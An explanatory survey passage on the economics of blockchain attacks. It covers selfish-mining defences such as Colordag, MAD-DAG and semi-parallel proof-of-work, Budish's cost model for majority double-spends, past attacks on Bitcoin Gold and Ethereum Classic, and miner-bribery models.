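Abraham and colleagues prove that if every miner has less than half of the mining power, honest mining is a best reply in all but a fraction ε of possible histories. This holds even for a miner who knows in advance who will find each block and when each message will arrive. But N must be large enough that such a miner almost never finds most of the blocks in any stretch of N blocks of one colour.

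N = 10,000 is not enough against a miner with 49% of the power, although Abraham and colleagues present it as enough in an example. That miner would find more than half of 10,000 blocks about 2% of the time. For the running time and ε in the example, the inequality in their proof requires an N of about six million, or nearly 60,000 if the largest miner has 40% of the power and about 9,000 if she has 25%. With N this large, rewards could take months or years to become final. Abraham and colleagues expect much smaller values to work against a miner who can't see the future, but their proof doesn't cover those values.

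### MAD-DAG

Bar-Zur and colleagues tested Colordag with values of N that a real network could use, and proposed two changes. The "MAD" in the name of their design, MAD-DAG, stands for "mutual assured destruction".

The first change is to which blocks count when the difficulty is adjusted. Colordag keeps the number of rewarded blocks constant, so when an attacker cancels rewards, the puzzle becomes easier and she recovers part of her loss. MAD-DAG counts every block on the longest chain, as Bitcoin does. In the last two rows of the table above, this lowers the attacker's income from 15 to 11. It also lowers the honest miners' income from 85 to 62, so the change may not deter a miner who can afford to outlast them.

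Colordag cancels only the subsidy, so a miner can still profit from forking a block with high fees. The second change, used in MAD-DAG, is to void payments as well. If two branches are equally long, the next block can refer to both. The payments in all the tied blocks then return to the queue, and the new block can include them. A selfish miner therefore has to make her branch strictly longer to keep its fees.

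Destroying only the fees would leave miners their extractable value, the profit from ordering trades, so MAD-DAG voids the trades themselves.

The rule also gives petty-compliant miners, who choose the more profitable branch in a tie, a reason not to help the attacker. Even if the attacker leaves high-fee payments unclaimed for these miners, a miner who refers to both branches can claim those payments as well as the ones in the tied blocks.

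To measure resistance, Bar-Zur and colleagues compute the best strategy for one selfish miner against honest miners. The full model has about 100 million states even with branches limited to five blocks, so they simplify it in ways that favour the attacker. The thresholds for the two DAG designs are therefore lower bounds. In the last three rows of the next table, a payment with a very high fee arrives about once every hundred blocks, and all other miners join the attacker's branch in a tie.

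| Setting | Bitcoin | Colordag | MAD-DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, γ = ½ | 25% | 34% | 39% |
| Rare fee worth 2 subsidies | Near 0 | Near 0 | Above 30% |
| Rare fee worth 4 subsidies | Near 0 | Near 0 | 19.9% |
| Rare fee worth 8 subsidies | Near 0 | Near 0 | 11% |

The first row uses N = 25, and the others use N = 15. For the rare fees, Bar-Zur and colleagues tested a version of Colordag with MAD-DAG's difficulty rule, which they had found more secure than the original.

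Colordag fails here because a miner of almost any size can gain by trying to replace the block that contains the high fee. If she produces a tie, the other miners join her and she keeps the fee. Under MAD-DAG, the tie voids both blocks.

The model uses only one colour and assumes that honest blocks arrive instantly, so it leaves out accidental forks. In a real network, an accidental tie could void honest miners' payments too. The rule also makes disruption slightly easier, because an attacker can void payments by drawing level with the honest chain instead of overtaking it. By Nakamoto's catch-up formula, an attacker with 30% of the mining power is 7/3 times as likely to draw level from a given distance as to get one block ahead.

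### Several puzzles for each block

Parallel proof-of-work protocols replace the single hard puzzle for each block with L easier ones. Each solution is a vote for the previous block, and L votes complete a new block. Small miners earn rewards more often, and blocks arrive more regularly. Replacing a block takes L solutions, so an attacker can't do it with a single lucky one.

Individual votes are easier to manipulate, though. Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Voting-Based Semi-Parallel Proof-of-Work Protocol*, examine miners who hide their own votes and use them to displace honest ones. Against Tailstorm, a design that arranges votes in a tree, such a miner's share of the rewards reaches

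(α/(1 − α)) × (L − 1)/L,

however badly connected she is. The attack pays for any miner with more than 1/L of the hash power. If L = 50, the threshold is at most 2%, and a miner with 30% of the power gets 42% of the rewards.

Tailstorm is meant to discourage withholding by reducing the reward for a block whose votes branch instead of following one another. But it reduces the reward for every vote in the block equally, so the attacker's share of the rewards doesn't fall. A later variant, DAG-style voting, penalises a vote more when fewer of the block's other votes come before or after it. Doger and Ulukus found that this helps against small attackers but favours an attacker with more than a third of the mining power, whose votes can then outnumber the surviving honest votes. In Bobtail, another parallel design, they found an attack that is profitable for a miner of any size.

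The papers on Tailstorm and DAG-style voting had reported better results, but they measured an attacker's reward relative to the chain's progress. Doger and Ulukus measure the attacker's share of all rewards, reasoning that honest miners may leave if their own share shrinks.

In their own semi-parallel protocol, most votes form a single line. At most two votes can be parallel, and only if they build on the same earlier votes. The next vote can refer to both, and the two share one reward. While a miner hides several votes, other miners will usually extend the line without them.

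Each vote also contains the total fees on a proposed list of payments and the hash of that list. The list itself stays secret until there are L votes, so rivals can't copy it. Miners then adopt the valid list with the highest total fees. Nearly all of those fees go to the voters in the next block, which gives them a reason to choose that list. Its author keeps a small part, so she has a reason to publish it.

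Doger and Ulukus computed the best withholding strategy against the semi-parallel protocol and against Bitcoin. With γ = ½, the attacker earned less under the semi-parallel protocol. When γ was below 0.3 and she had more than 29% of the mining power, she earned slightly less under Bitcoin, because a poorly connected attacker loses most ties there, whereas the semi-parallel protocol always pays her half.

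The gain against double-spending is larger. With L = 50 and an attacker who has 25% of the mining power, the risk of a double-spend falls to about 0.01% in less than two block intervals, while Bitcoin needs 22 blocks to reach 0.1%. The calculation assumes that votes cross the network within one second and lists of payments within ten seconds.

Each vote takes up roughly 200 bytes, except the first in a block, which takes up about 1.8 kilobytes because it refers to all the votes in the previous block. With L = 50, votes add about 12 kilobytes per block. Complexity is a bigger drawback, since miners need separate rules for votes, payment lists, fee sharing and lists that their authors fail to publish. Doger and Ulukus analyse attacks on block rewards and on fees separately, so a strategy that combines the two might still be profitable. They also do not examine censorship.

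### Which designs are in use

Ethereum, a large network, paid for stale blocks for years until it stopped using proof of work. Kaspa, a proof-of-work network, uses a DAG, but Bar-Zur and colleagues note that the research behind such designs focused on speed and security and did not analyse selfish mining. The evidence for Colordag, MAD-DAG and the semi-parallel protocol comes from proofs and computed strategies, not from networks where miners have money at stake.

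## What it costs to deter a majority attack

All the remedies for withholding assume that nobody holds half of the hash power. But anyone can join a proof-of-work network, so a rich enough attacker could bring more hash power than all the honest miners combined. He could then double-spend at will, because a majority miner's chain eventually overtakes the honest chain, however far behind it starts. Only the expense of the attack could stop him.

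In *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018), the economist Eric Budish asked how much a network must pay its miners to make a majority attack unprofitable. He published an expanded version, *Trust at Scale* (2025), in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. His conclusion follows from two premises by simple algebra.

### Two premises and a conclusion

The first premise is Kroll and colleagues' free-entry condition, applied to a single block. If honest miners run N machines, each machine costs c per average block interval, and a block pays P, then

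Nc = P.

The second premise is that an attack has to cost more than it yields, or someone will carry it out. Suppose an outsider brings A times as many machines as the honest miners have, with A greater than 1, and runs them for t block intervals. If V is his gain from the attack, the network is safe only if

A × t × Nc > V.

Since Nc equals P, we can replace it and divide:

P > V / (A × t).

The product A × t is the cost of the attack measured in blocks of honest work. The reward for each block must therefore exceed the gain from an attack divided by A × t. That gain is one-off, but the network has to pay the reward every ten minutes for as long as it exists, whether or not anybody attacks.

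Budish also derives how long an attack takes. Let n be the number of blocks in which the attacker makes payments that he means to reverse, plus the number that his victims wait before they deliver. The honest miners need n intervals on average to produce these blocks. If the attacker is then i blocks behind, he has to gain i + 1 blocks to overtake them, and he gains A − 1 per interval on average. This gives

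t = n + the sum over i from 0 to n of Pr(he is i blocks behind) × (i + 1)/(A − 1).

A bare majority is a poor choice for an attacker because A − 1 is then close to zero. If n = 6, an attacker with 51% of the total power needs 42 intervals on average and pays for 45 blocks' worth of work. The cheapest attack uses 61% of the power, takes 7.5 intervals and costs 11.7 blocks' worth of work. A sensible attacker would therefore use more power than the term "51% attack" implies.

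### What a billion-dollar attack requires

Suppose that an attack costs twelve blocks' worth of work and yields $1 billion. The reward must then exceed

$1 billion / 12 = $83 million per block,

or about $4.4 trillion a year. Budish puts the average reward in recent years at about $250,000 per block. With average fees of 0.021 bitcoins and a price of about $72,000, a block in 2026 pays about $227,000. This is less than a three-hundredth of what the example requires, and by the same formula it deters only attacks worth up to $2.7 million.

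Whether anyone could gain a billion dollars depends on how people use the network. An attacker would make as many large payments as he could, from many addresses, to exchanges and other businesses that give him something valuable in return, and then reverse the payments. The more useful Bitcoin becomes for large transactions, the more he can take.

Budish illustrates this with an attacker who can reverse as much value per block as honest users normally transfer. If he makes payments for an hour and his victims wait another hour, the attack costs 20 blocks' worth of work and gains him the value that honest users normally transfer in six blocks. Deterring him therefore requires paying miners at least 6/20, or 30%, of everything users transfer.

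The required spending also rises in proportion to the gain from an attack, so deterring an attack that would gain $10 billion costs ten times as much as deterring one that would gain $1 billion. Most computer security is cheaper because breaking a good cipher takes vastly more computation than using it.

Some economists reply that conventional finance is expensive too. *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (Leshno, Pass and Shi, 2024) cites an estimate that payment companies collected $2.2 trillion in revenue in 2022. These economists accept both premises and dispute only how bad the conclusion is. But the $2.2 trillion paid for a worldwide system in which far more than a billion dollars is at stake, while Bitcoin would need twice that amount to withstand the single attack in our example.

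### Why the attack may cost almost nothing

So far we have counted the cost of the attacker's machines and the proceeds of the double-spend, but not the reward he collects for every block on his branch once it replaces the honest one. In the attack with 61% of the power, he produces 11.7 blocks on average. Under free entry, each block costs him P to produce and earns him a reward of P, so his net cost is zero.

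Budish's first version credited the attacker with only as many rewards as the honest miners could have earned in the same time. For this attack, the net cost would still have been 4.3 blocks' worth. The published version counts all of his blocks and proves that the net cost is zero under three conditions:

- His hash power costs no more than that of honest miners.
- The difficulty does not rise on his branch.
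- The price of the coin does not fall.

In *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, Budish, Gans and Halaburda (2023) include transaction fees and find that the cost of a majority attack can even be slightly negative for an attacker who is already a miner.

A higher block reward doesn't help under these conditions, because it raises the attacker's income as much as his costs. Leshno and colleagues prove that longer waits and close monitoring don't help either if miners can freely hire computing power at a constant price. The attacker can behave normally until the merchant accepts the payment, then start building a branch from a block before the payment, so a merchant watching the network until then has nothing to detect. Leshno and colleagues conclude that the size of the reward doesn't matter, because an attack is deterred only if the attacker's payoff is lower than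 an honest miner's, and Bitcoin pays both the same.

In practice, each of the three conditions can fail. An attacker who needs hash power quickly may have to pay more for it than established miners do, whether he buys machines, rents them or bribes their owners. News of the attack may lower the price of the coin, and he can't sell his newly mined coins for 100 blocks. Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, so an adjustment rarely matters in a short attack, but many smaller networks adjust theirs more often.

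Let κ be the fraction by which his costs exceed those of honest miners, and Δ the fraction by which the price falls. If the difficulty stays the same, his net cost is

(κ + Δ) × A × t × P + Δ × V.

The second term accounts for the double-spender's old coins, which he gets back but which are now worth less too. Suppose in our example that he pays 10% more than honest miners and the price falls by 10%. He loses $100 million on his old coins, so his remaining cost must exceed $900 million, which requires a reward of $375 million per block. The $83 million figure assumes that the attacker loses all of his mining income, and the reward must be much higher if he keeps most of it.

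### When the attacker's machines lose their value

Nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, though these results would suggest that someone should have done so long ago. Budish attributes this to specialised mining machines. Since 2013, Bitcoin miners have mostly used chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. He estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers would add only about 0.05% to the network's hash power.

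To gain a majority, an outsider has to buy about as many specialised machines as the honest miners already own. If the attack destroys Bitcoin's value, those machines become worthless, and the attacker loses their purchase price as well as the cost of running them for an hour or two.

To compare the two, split the running cost c into the cost of capital, rC, and the cost of electricity, where C is the price of a machine and r covers interest and wear per block interval. If capital makes up a fraction μ of total costs, then rCN = μP, and all the machines together are worth

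NC = μP / r.

Budish assumes that μ is 0.4 and that machines cost their owners 50% a year in interest and lost value, which makes r about 0.0008% per block. With a reward of $250,000, the machines are worth $12.5 billion, close to what it would cost to buy them at retail prices. P need only exceed V × r/μ, or 0.002% of V, to deter an attacker who would lose all of this. For a gain of $1 billion, that is $20,000 per block instead of $83 million, a reduction of between three and four orders of magnitude. Bitcoin's present reward is more than enough to deter such an attack.

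Even a small fall in the price of the coin can cause an attacker a large loss on mining machines. Miners' electricity bills stay the same when their income drops, so the whole loss falls on the 40% of income that pays for the machines. By Budish's formula, a permanent fall of 10% in the price of bitcoin would take 25% off the value of a machine, and a fall of 40% would make it worthless. An attacker who bought $12.5 billion of machines would lose $1 billion on them if the price fell by 3.2%. An attacker who was already a miner and needed only half as many machines would lose $1 billion if the price fell by 6.4%.

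However, the machines don't deter the attacker if the price of bitcoin stays the same. Deterrence then depends on users losing confidence, and the resulting fall in price also hurts everyone who holds bitcoins or mines honestly. The more an attacker could gain, the further the price has to fall, and an attacker who has bet on a collapse would profit from it. Budish doubts that a financial system can rest on such a threat.

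Users could also punish the attacker by switching to a different hash function, which would make his specialised mining machines useless, along with those of every honest miner. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, has pointed out that this works only once. Until manufacturers have designed chips for the new function, miners have to use ordinary computers, and an attacker can use these to attack again because another switch would not make them useless.

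### Making large payments wait

Merchants can raise A × t by waiting longer. The next table uses Budish's formula for the cheapest attack at each length. It shows the reward needed to deter a gain of $1 billion and the largest gain that the 2026 reward of $227,000 would deter. The figures ignore the attacker's mining income and any loss on his machines.

| Blocks with payments to reverse, plus waiting | Attacker's share of power | Cost in blocks of honest work | Reward needed per block | Largest gain deterred in 2026 |
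|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (one hour) | 61% | 11.7 | $85 million | $2.7 million |
| 12 (two hours) | 59% | 20.0 | $50 million | $4.5 million |
| 36 (six hours) | 56% | 50.2 | $20 million | $11 million |
| 144 (one day) | 54% | 174 | $5.7 million | $40 million |
| 1,008 (one week) | 52% | 1,099 | $0.9 million | $249 million |

A week's wait makes the attack almost a hundred times as expensive, but deterring a billion-dollar attack would still take four times the present reward. The table also overstates the cost of the attack, because the attacker earns rewards during the wait. Waiting multiplies his loss on each block, so it doesn't deter him if those rewards cover his expenses.

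Budish considers long waits more promising if people use the blockchain only for occasional large transfers. They would make small payments elsewhere and settle the balance on the blockchain. The small payments would depend on some other source of trust, such as a company's reputation or a contract that a court can enforce.

### Victims who attack back

Budish's second condition assumes that the attacker keeps what he has taken. Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues question this assumption in *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020). The original branch still exists after the attack, and the victim can also buy hash power. If she extends that branch until it is the longest again, she recovers her coins.

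Moroz and colleagues model the conflict as a game in which the two sides take turns. On each turn, a side can either give up or pay to overtake the other's branch. Every attack lowers the value of the disputed coins, and a victim who gives up also loses some reputation. The attacker is anonymous and has no reputation to protect.

Suppose an exchange loses coins worth $10,000. Each attack, by either side, has a net cost of $2,000 and reduces the value of the coins by $1,000, and giving up would cost the exchange $1,500 in reputation. After eight attacks, the coins are worth only $2,000, so the attacker has nothing to gain from a ninth. After nine, they are worth $1,000, but the exchange would still fight for them, because it would lose $1,000 by paying $2,000 to recover them and $1,500 by giving up. The attacker can therefore expect the exchange to respond to every attack that might be profitable,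 so his best choice is not to attack at all.

If the coins lose a fixed fraction of their original value each round, this equilibrium exists whenever the victim's loss of reputation is larger than the amount lost per round. Here the loss of reputation is $1,500 and the loss per round is $1,000, so the condition holds. The threat costs nothing as long as everyone believes it, so it could protect large payments without a higher block reward.

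A victim's threat to counterattack must be believable to deter an attacker. Budish objects that every business that accepts large payments would need to be able to organise a majority attack at very short notice. A small merchant could hardly do this herself, although she might pay a service to do it. The attacks and counterattacks would also disrupt everyone else's payments, and the model leaves out this disruption.

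### Courts and the community

Legal punishment raises the cost of an attack without raising the block reward. An exchange that lost a billion dollars would presumably call the police, and it may know the attacker's identity because the attacker was a customer. Budish agrees that this could deter an attacker, but he asks what purpose mining then serves, since Nakamoto wanted a system that works without trusted institutions and this protection depends on the courts.

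Police and courts also deter theft far more cheaply. A bank doesn't need enough guards to fight off every possible gang, because the guards can call the police and the robbers risk prison. Bitcoin, in Budish's terms, has only the guards. One police force protects many banks at once, and the threat of prison prevents crimes that the courts would otherwise have to deal with. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, courts and prisons, roughly a fifteenth of what our billion-dollar example requires.

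The objection is strong against Nakamoto's original aim. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether her bitcoins are safe, because real attackers are subject to the law. But the law is of little use against an attacker whom nobody can identify or whose government protects him.

If users notice that a branch has reversed valid payments, they can also set their nodes to ignore it, even if it is the longest, and the attacker then gains nothing. Leshno and colleagues think this is an important reason why Bitcoin has not suffered a majority attack. In March 2013, Bitcoin's developers and miners agreed on which branch to keep within hours, though a software fault had caused that split and nobody had an interest in defending the wrong branch.

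Such agreement is harder when a large sum is in dispute. Budish asks whether a bank would want to depend on an informal group of developers and miners to decide if it had really been robbed of billions. People with the power to correct the record can also be tempted to use it for other purposes. In May 2019, a hacker stole about $40 million in bitcoins from the exchange Binance. The theft was a valid transaction under the network's rules, but Binance's chief executive considered asking large mining pools to reverse it through a reorganisation before dropping the idea.

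### A protocol that stops instead of going back

Leshno and colleagues propose a protocol, Stubborn Nakamoto, that makes the refusal automatic. It works like Bitcoin as long as nobody attacks, but before treating a payment as final, each node waits long enough to learn whether any other node has seen a conflicting record. If there is no conflict, the node accepts the payment and never reverses it, however long a rival branch becomes. If the node can't safely continue, it stops adding payments.

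Leshno and colleagues remove the assumption behind the second premise, that a majority of the hash power can rewrite the record. They prove that if every message between honest nodes arrives within a known time, even an attacker with unlimited computing power and money cannot make two honest nodes finalise conflicting payments. The cost of a successful double-spend is then infinite, whatever miners earn.

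The attacker can still halt the network. Leshno and colleagues prove that the network then cannot restart without outside help, for example from users who agree on which record is correct. A node that joins late needs such help because it can't tell when the messages it receives were first sent. An attacker could show it a branch he had just produced and claim the branch was old. Newcomers have a similar difficulty under inertial mining.

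For a merchant, a payment system that stops for a day is much better than one that reverses payments she has already received. A stoppage is still a serious weakness, particularly if the attacker wants to cause disruption. Budish adds that if a trusted group has to restart the network, that group could perhaps have kept the records in the first place. The comparison is not quite fair, because the group acts only in an emergency and doesn't control everyday payments, but the group does become worth bribing or threatening.

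### Why the protocol cannot punish only the attacker

The losses that might deter a majority attacker, a lower coin price and worthless mining machines, also fall on honest miners. A protocol that could fine only the attacker would be better. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that no protocol like Bitcoin's can guarantee such a targeted penalty against an attacker with half of the hash power or more.

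The theorem covers every protocol that must keep working while honest participants come and go without notice. To see why, suppose two groups of miners, X and Y, have equal power. If X hears nothing from Y, it must keep confirming payments, because Y may have switched off its machines. The same is true of Y.

Now suppose that the miners in X are dishonest. They ignore Y, confirm conflicting payments among themselves, and publish their whole record later. Someone who arrives then sees two records, each of which looks like it came from honest miners who never heard from the other group. If the protocol has a rule that punishes X in this case, the same rule would also punish X if its miners were honest and Y had behaved this way instead.

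Colordag and MAD-DAG avoid this difficulty by penalising both sides of a fork, but that deters only an attacker with less than half of the mining power.

Budish and colleagues find an exception among proof-of-stake protocols, in which participants lock up coins instead of running machines. Suppose a block becomes final only when the owners of two thirds of the locked coins have signed it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, the owners of at least one third of the coins must have signed both. Their signatures prove it, so the protocol can then destroy those coins.

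The exception holds only if the attacker owns less than two thirds of the locked coins, because otherwise he can prevent the punishment. Messages must also arrive within a known time, so that others learn of the attack before he can withdraw his coins. Proof-of-work networks can't use this method, because mining machines exist outside the ledger and the protocol can't confiscate them.

### Attacks on Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic

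Budish circulated his argument publicly on 3 May 2018. Two weeks later, someone took about $18.6 million in a series of double-spends on Bitcoin Gold, a smaller currency split off from Bitcoin. This was 74% of the currency's average daily transfer value over the previous week. Ethereum Classic, which continued Ethereum's original chain after a split, suffered several such attacks in 2019 and 2020.

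The amounts and depths in the next table come from Budish. The costs are rough estimates that assume free entry. For example, Bitcoin Gold was worth $1.0 billion in May 2018, with about 17 million coins in existence. Each block paid 12.5 new coins, worth about $735, so replacing 22 blocks would have cost about $16,000 before subtracting the attacker's mining income.

| Attack | Blocks replaced in the deepest reorganisation | Amount taken | Estimated cost of replacing them |
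|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | 22 | $18.6 million | $16,000 |
| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | 140 | $1.1 million | $3,000 |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | 16 | $72,000 | $2,200 |
| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | 3,700 | $5.6 million | $88,000 |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | 4,200 | $1.7 million | $97,000 |

The attackers may have paid more than honest miners did, and some of the gains came from several reorganisations while the cost estimates cover only the deepest. This doesn't matter much, because in every case the gain was far larger than the cost of the work, as we would expect from the second premise. Even if the first attacker had run one and a half times the honest miners' power for four full days, it would have cost about $0.6 million at the same rate.

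The attacks also tested several of the replies. Waiting for more confirmations helps little on a network where each extra block costs an attacker about $24. The Bitcoin Gold team advised exchanges to wait longer in 2018. In January 2020, Binance required 12 confirmations, but the attacker replaced about 15 blocks, and Binance then raised its requirement to 20. On Ethereum Classic, the first attacker of August 2020 replaced more than 13 hours of blocks.

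Bitcoin Gold also changed its hash function after the first attack, but this did not prevent the later ones. According to Moroz and colleagues, its price fell after the 2018 attack but rose after the one in January 2020.

In February 2020, victims of attacks on Bitcoin Gold appeared to strike back. Eight reorganisations, worth about $120,000 in total, formed three separate contests, and in one of them each side attacked twice. If these were counterattacks, they show that victims can retaliate. But nobody attacks in the model's equilibrium, so the attackers in these cases either didn't expect retaliation or thought they could outlast it.

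No one is known to have double-spent on Bitcoin with a majority of the hash power, although many of its payments are worth more than the $2.7 million in our calculation. Specialised machines could explain this. Moroz and colleagues suggest it may also be because many large payments are between parties who trust each other or between two accounts of the same owner. Fear of prosecution may also play a part. We can't tell from the absence of attacks how much each of these matters.

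Specialised machines protect a network only if they have no better use elsewhere. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that enough hash power to attack a smaller network is relatively cheap to rent, and the machines' owners risk little. In February 2020, a single pool with 16% of Bitcoin's hash power had more than three times the entire hash power of Bitcoin Cash, which uses the same puzzle. If the pool had attacked Bitcoin Cash and destroyed the coin's value, its machines could have gone back to mining bitcoins the same day. Bitcoin SV, which also uses this puzzle, suffered majority attacks in June and August 2021, when it was worth more than $2 billion.

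## Rented power, bribes and mining pools

Specialised machines deter a majority attacker only if he owns them. In Budish's calculation, an attacker who ruins Bitcoin also ruins the $12.5 billion of equipment he bought for the attack. If he rents the machines for a few hours, the loss falls on their owners. Owners can also lose control of their machines without knowing it. The mining company Braiins reported in its *SECURITY ALERT* that on 20 November 2026 someone rerouted the connections of more than a thousand mining sites to an impostor pool, for between 6 and 49 minutes at a time.

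### Hiring a majority

Nakamoto expected a miner with a majority to protect her future income. Joseph Bonneau replied in 2016 that someone who holds a majority for only a few hours has no such income to protect. In *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) credit him with the first peer-reviewed account of bribery attacks.

An attacker can pay the owners of mining hardware directly for their hash power, though they may take his money and mine for themselves. He can also open a pool that pays more than its members would earn elsewhere, as Qubic did on Monero, and check their work before he pays. Or he can leave money on his own branch of the blockchain for whoever extends it. Braiins advertises a market where buyers can obtain hash power within minutes.

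Suppose an attacker hires 61% of Bitcoin's existing machines, and their owners want 3% more than they would earn by mining. By Budish's formula, he needs 11.7 blocks on average to replace an hour's payments. At $227,000 per block, he pays the owners about $2.7 million and gets nearly all of it back in block rewards, so the attack costs him about $80,000. If the price fell 10%, his new coins would lose another $270,000 in value. The same fall would cut the value of the network's machines by about a quarter, or nearly $3 billion, but their owners would bear that loss.

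An attacker would find it hard to rent that much power. Rental markets offer only the machines that owners have put up for rent, so he also has to win over owners who would otherwise mine honestly. If they guess his purpose, they will want compensation for the risk to their machines. The amount each owner wants will depend on how much influence she thinks she has on the outcome.

### The whale attack

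An attacker can also bribe miners without knowing who they are. Liao and Katz, in *Incentivizing Double-Spend Collusion in Bitcoin*, call their version the whale attack, after a payment whose sender attached a fee of 291 bitcoins, perhaps by mistake.

The attack starts like an ordinary double-spend. If the attacker's secret branch is still shorter than the public one after the merchant has delivered, he publishes it anyway and offers a very large fee in each new block. Miners can collect these fees only by extending his branch.

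A miner who joins him earns something only if his branch wins, and one who stays earns something only if it loses. Let δ be the extra fee, measured in ordinary block rewards. She does better to join if

(chance that his branch wins if she joins) × (her share of the power on his branch) × (1 + δ) > (chance that his branch loses if she stays) × (her share of the power on the public branch).

Suppose the attacker has 20% of the hash power and is three blocks behind, so he has to gain four to overtake the public branch. If a miner with another 20% joins him, his chance of success rises to (0.4/0.6)⁴, or 19.8%, and she has half of the power on his branch. If she stays on the public branch, she has a quarter of the power there, and his branch has a 99.6% chance of losing. Joining him is more profitable for her if 0.099 × (1 + δ) > 0.249, where δ is the extra fee in block rewards, so a fee of about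 1.5 block rewards is enough. A miner with 10% of the hash power would need about 10 block rewards, and one with 5% would need about 24.

Large miners are cheaper to bribe in this model because their support makes the attack more likely to succeed. Liao and Katz assume that each miner considers only her own mining power and the attacker's. If she expected others to join as well, she would accept a smaller bribe.

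The simulation of the attack used the shares of mining power that the largest Bitcoin pools had in summer 2016. The attacker had 18.8% of the power and offered enough in fees to bring the total on his branch to 76%. The last column values the fees at the 2026 block reward.

| Blocks behind when the bribes begin | Average total fees, in block rewards | Value in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | $0.6 million |
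| 3 | 40 | $9 million |
| 6 | 768 | $174 million |

The attack is profitable if the double-spend brings in more than this. The attacker can reduce the cost by building up a secret lead before he pays the merchant. But bribing only a slim majority to save money can increase the cost. With 53% of the power on his branch, the race can drag on, and each block he falls behind raises the fee he must offer for the next one. In the simulation, the average cost at 53% exceeded 10²⁰ block rewards, far more than all the bitcoins that will ever exist.

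The model leaves out any fall in the value of the coin, so a miner with 20% of the mining power compares a few block rewards and ignores what may happen to her machines.

### A miner with 1% of the power

Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, includes this loss and reaches the opposite conclusion about size. A successful attack hurts every miner, but each one considers only the damage that her own decision causes. Let s be her share of the power, R the block reward and T the length of the attack in blocks. Let v be the total loss to all miners if the attack succeeds, measured in block rewards, and f the chance that her choice decides the outcome. She accepts any bribe larger than

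(T + f × v) × s × R.

The first term covers the rewards she gives up while she works for the attacker, and the second covers the extra risk to her future income.

On Budish's figures, all of Bitcoin's mining machines are worth about 50,000 block rewards. If an attack makes them worthless, a miner with 1% of the power has a 500-block-reward share of the common loss, or $114 million. If the attack lasts 12 blocks and she takes part, she also gives up 0.12 of a block reward, about $27,000.

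If she had to be paid for the whole loss, no attacker could afford many miners like her. But suppose there are 100 miners of her size and the attack needs 51 of them. Her choice matters only if exactly 50 of the others accept. If she thinks that every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1%. The bribe that tips her is then

0.12 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.12 block rewards, or about $1.2 million.

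Suppose the attacker offers six. In the cases where her choice doesn't matter, her result compared with an ordinary day is as follows:

| In block rewards | Attack fails anyway | Attack succeeds anyway |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0 | −500 |
| She accepts | +5.88 | −494.12 |

If she accepts, she is 5.88 block rewards better off in either column. But accepting also has a 1% chance of causing her to lose 500 block rewards, an expected loss of 5. Her expected private gain from accepting is therefore 0.88 of a block reward, or $200,000.

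Bribing sixty miners who reason this way would cost the attacker 360 block rewards, or $82 million. Those sixty would together lose 30,000 block rewards, and the other forty would lose 20,000 without receiving anything. All the miners would be better off if they all refused, but none can bring this about alone.

The result is sensitive to f. If she is sure the attack will succeed, or sure it will fail, she expects her choice to make no difference, and $27,000 is enough. If she thinks each of the others is as likely to accept as to refuse, the chance that she is decisive rises to 8%, and she wants 40 block rewards. An attacker can therefore pay smaller bribes by convincing miners that the attack is certain to succeed.

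Newman also designs a scheme that adjusts the bribe after every block, offering more when the race is close and almost nothing once the result is clear. In his Bitcoin example, miners who each have at most 5% of the power together control 60% and take the bribes, while the rest stay honest. Replacing 150 blocks, about a day's worth, costs just under 2,000 block rewards on average. Using Newman's higher estimate of what miners stand to lose, paying all of them for their whole loss would cost more than 158,000 block rewards.

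The scheme works only if miners believe that the attacker would really pay the bribes, which in an unlucky race could reach 376,000 block rewards, or $85 billion at the 2026 reward. He also has to pay in something other than the coin he is attacking, since the attack would ruin its value. No one outside the industry knows how much of the mining power belongs to small owners.

### A bribe that depends on success

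In Newman's scheme, miners receive their bribes for taking part. An attacker with less money may prefer to pay only if the attack succeeds, and whale fees work this way because they exist only on his branch. Our miner then has to consider how likely success is. If it has a probability of p when she joins, she accepts a bribe B only if

p × B > 0.12 + 500f.

When f is 1%, she wants a bribe of at least 10 block rewards if the chance of success is 50%, and at least 102 if it is 5%. If she expects everyone else to refuse, no bribe is large enough, because she would never receive it.

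Karakostas and colleagues prove a general version of this for proof-of-stake networks. If the attacker pays participants for following instructions, whether or not the attack succeeds, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to be honest. A single participant can take the money at no risk, because the attack will fail without the others. If the attacker pays only when the attack succeeds, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone is honest and one in which everyone takes the bribe.

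Conditional bribes therefore leave the honest equilibrium intact, but that equilibrium depends on what miners expect of each other. To break it, the attacker has to convince most of them at once that the rest will join. He might do so by starting with a large share of the mining power himself, or by paying the first few miners whether or not the attack succeeds.

### What a large miner does

A miner with 20% of the power would lose 10,000 block rewards, or $2.3 billion, if the attack destroyed the coin. If her chance of being decisive is also 20%, the bribe has to exceed 2,000 block rewards to cover her expected loss. That loss is 400 times as large as the small miner's, although she has only twenty times the power.

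She will probably refuse, and she may spend money to stop the attack. Lowering the attack's chance of success by ten percentage points is worth up to 1,000 block rewards to her, or $227 million. She could rent machines to defend the public branch or pay smaller miners to stay on it. The same reduction is worth only 50 block rewards to a miner with 1%, who would rather let someone else pay for it.

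A few large miners who work together can protect the network. In one of Newman's examples, miners with up to 20% of the mining power each are small enough to bribe, but the attack fails if two miners with 15% agree to resist. A network of many small miners is harder to take over by agreement among the miners but easier by bribery.

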